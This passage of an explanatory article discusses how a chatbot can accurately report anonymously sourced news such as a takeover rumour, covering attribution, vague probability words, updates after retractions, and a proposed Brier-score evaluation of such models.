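| "A is buying B for $40 a share." | It turns talks into a purchase and drops the source. |
| "A is reportedly buying B." | It still describes a purchase, and leaves out who reported it. |
| "According to the newspaper, A will buy B." | It credits the newspaper with a claim that the newspaper didn't make. |
| "Twelve outlets have confirmed the talks." | It counts reposts as confirmation. |
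| "Unverified rumours claim that A wants B." | It hides the fact that a newspaper vouched for two people. |

A better answer would be: "Neither company has announced a deal. On Tuesday the newspaper reported that A was in advanced talks to buy B at $40 a share, citing two people familiar with the matter. B declined to comment. The other articles I found repeat that report." This answer begins with what is certain and names the outlet. It also keeps "advanced talks", describes the sources as the newspaper did and doesn't present the other articles as new evidence.

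A one-sentence answer can keep most of this: "The newspaper reports takeover talks, citing unnamed sources, but neither company has announced a deal." A longer answer that repeats the price later should attribute it again, because a reader may copy only that sentence.

Many answers are vaguest where they express doubt. Icard cites an experiment in which people gave the word "possible" probabilities from 4% to 80%, with an average of 62%. "Probable" averaged lower, at 51%, and ranged from 10% to 99%. A chatbot that calls the takeover "possible" may therefore lead one user to expect it and another to dismiss it. Describing the evidence is usually clearer. If the user asks how likely a deal is, the chatbot can add that about a third of takeover rumours in one American study led to a bid within a year, and that the share was higher for reports of actual talks.

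Accusations need more care. If three unnamed employees tell the newspaper that B hid its losses, the answer can read, "The newspaper reports, citing three employees it doesn't name, that B hid losses from A. B denies this." The denial belongs next to the accusation, but it doesn't settle whether the accusation is true. If the only source is an anonymous publisher that accuses a private person, the answer can read, "I found no report of this from a publisher I could identify," which is accurate and doesn't spread the details.

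### When the story changes

An answer based on unnamed sources can go out of date within hours, so it should include the date of the report. Suppose A then announces an offer of $42 a share. The chatbot should cite the announcement, and if it gave the $40 figure earlier in the same conversation, it should point out the change. It should not write that A has "confirmed the report", because the newspaper was right about the talks but at least out of date on the price.

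If the newspaper retracts its story, the eleven reposts lose their value too, even if none of them publishes a correction. The probability of a bid should then fall below 33%, the rate for companies with a published rumour, to roughly the rate for similar companies without one, which is presumably far lower. The answer should be that the newspaper has retracted its report, not that the takeover was a hoax, because a newspaper may withdraw a story it can no longer support even if there were talks. Omitting the claim altogether would leave a user who had already heard it still believing it.

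More often, nothing happens. The merger study's figures for bids within a month, six months and a year let us estimate how quickly belief in a rumour should fade. An average rumour that has produced no bid after a month has about a 21% chance of producing one by the one-year mark. After six months, the chance is about 8%. A chatbot that finds the newspaper's story the following spring should mention the story's age and should not say the companies "are in talks".

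### A fair test

None of this shows that a model following the procedure would do better than one that trusts every newspaper or doubts every unnamed source. To find out, researchers would need a set of anonymously sourced reports whose outcomes are now known. They should collect every report on certain subjects, such as takeovers, appointments, court filings and policy announcements, from a fixed period instead of picking famous successes and failures. Each report needs a claim with a deadline, such as "A will make a public bid for B by 1 March". Some reports will never have a clear outcome, and the researchers should publish how many they left out for that reason.

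The 501 merger rumours are unsuitable because they are old enough for a model to have learned their outcomes in training. The reports should be newer than the model's training data, and the model's search should return only pages that existed on the day of the report, including reposts and any denials.

The model would then give a probability for each claim, and the researchers would calculate its Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts:

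Brier score = average of (probability − outcome)²

The score is the squared difference between the model's probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the claim came true and 0 if it didn't, so lower is better. A model that gives the takeover bid a 62% chance scores 0.14 if a bid follows and 0.38 if none does.

Suppose a third of the claims in the test are true. The following invented models show what the score rewards:

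| Model | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Gives every claim 0% | 0.333 |
| Gives every claim 10% | 0.277 |
| Gives every claim 33% | 0.222 |
| Gives the best-supported third of claims 70% and the rest 15%, and is right that often | 0.155 |
| Sorts the claims equally well but halves both probabilities | 0.200 |

A model that gives every claim a 33% probability scores badly, and so does a good model whose probabilities have been halved to make it more skeptical. The halved model still scores better of the two, because it gives stronger reports higher probabilities than weaker ones. The Brier score combines this ability with how high the probabilities are overall, so the researchers should also publish how many true and false claims each model accepts.

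The share of true claims also matters, because a test with very few would hardly penalise a model for disbelieving everything. If only one claim in twenty were true, a model that gave every claim a 0% probability would score 0.050, and one that gave every claim an accurate 5% would score 0.048.

To isolate the effect of anonymity, the researchers could use versions of each report that differ only in how they describe the source. They would also have to mark the written answers separately from the probability estimates, because a model could give a sensible 62% and still tell the user that A is buying B. They would check whether each answer names the outlet, keeps "in talks" and includes the denial.
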